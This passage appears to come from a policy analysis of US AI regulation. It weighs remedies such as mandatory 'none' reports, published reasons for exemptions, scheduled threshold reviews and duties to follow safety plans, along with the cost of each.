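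It isn't clear whether *Loper Bright* or the no-rights clause has decided any case about AI, and there have been few chances for either to do so. The 2024 draft rule on developers' reports to Commerce, which relied on a defence production law from 1950, might have been a good test, but Commerce never made it final. Access to frontier models before release is voluntary, and the rules on ideological neutrality apply to vendors through contracts. *Loper Bright* doesn't cover New York City's hiring rules, because it governs how federal judges review federal agencies.

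### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to make agencies report "none" when they have nothing to report. A missing document then counts as a failure, which it didn't under the first inventory order. OMB's 2025 memorandum already does this for exemptions by requiring an agency with no waivers or determinations to say so publicly. An official may still answer carelessly or falsely, but an auditor can compare the answer with other records.

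A duty to report "none" adds another document to the many that agencies already have to write. According to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026), a news story that cites GAO, the number of reports the department owed Congress rose from just over 500 in 2000 to more than 1,400 in 2020. Officials read new defence laws "almost line by line" to find the latest requirements, and finding and assigning them could take three to six months. As the headline indicates, the department now uses AI to write some of the reports. A duty to report "none" adds little to this work if one short form covers every requirement, but a lot if each directive has its own form.

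Publishing the reasons for exemptions lets outsiders dispute them, but it also gives officials a motive to write as little as possible. Many of the published reasons for leaving AI systems out of the high-impact category only restate the legal test. OMB's timetable didn't help, since agencies had to publish their reasons by April 2026 but GAO's list shows no due date for OMB's instructions on how to write them. A better instruction would require agencies to state the fact that decided each exemption. For a fraud score, that might be how many flagged claims investigators cleared. This would take more staff time, and a few facts, such as how a system catches fraud, would have to stay secret.

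Scheduled reviews let agencies update thresholds that have gone out of date. OMB has to update its guidance on agencies' use of AI by April 2027 and every two years after that until 2037. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by three-quarters each year, a threshold that was right at one review would be 16 times too high by the next one two years later. Annual reviews, which California's law requires, would cut that to four times. But more frequent reviews give companies less certainty and lobbyists more opportunities. Officials can change the classified threshold for hacking ability whenever they like, which avoids the delay, but outsiders won't know that it has changed.

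A scheduled review can also take place without changing anything. After a GAO recommendation, the Pentagon set up an annual review of whether its 2023 AI strategy needed updating. It issued a new strategy in January 2026 to speed up its use of AI, but it isn't clear whether the annual review played any part.

The last remedy is a duty to write a plan and follow it. When American states required factories only to write pollution plans, the early gains faded. A duty to follow the plan is stronger because it turns a general goal into specific promises that an inspector can check. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish.

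However, such a law can penalize developers for making ambitious promises. Suppose one developer promises to test its models every month and misses two months of the year, while another promises to test "regularly" and does so twice a year. The first has broken the law despite running ten tests, and the second has probably complied with only two. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by setting a minimum, such as a test every quarter, but they would then have to decide how much testing is enough, which is often a decision they hoped to leave to the plan.
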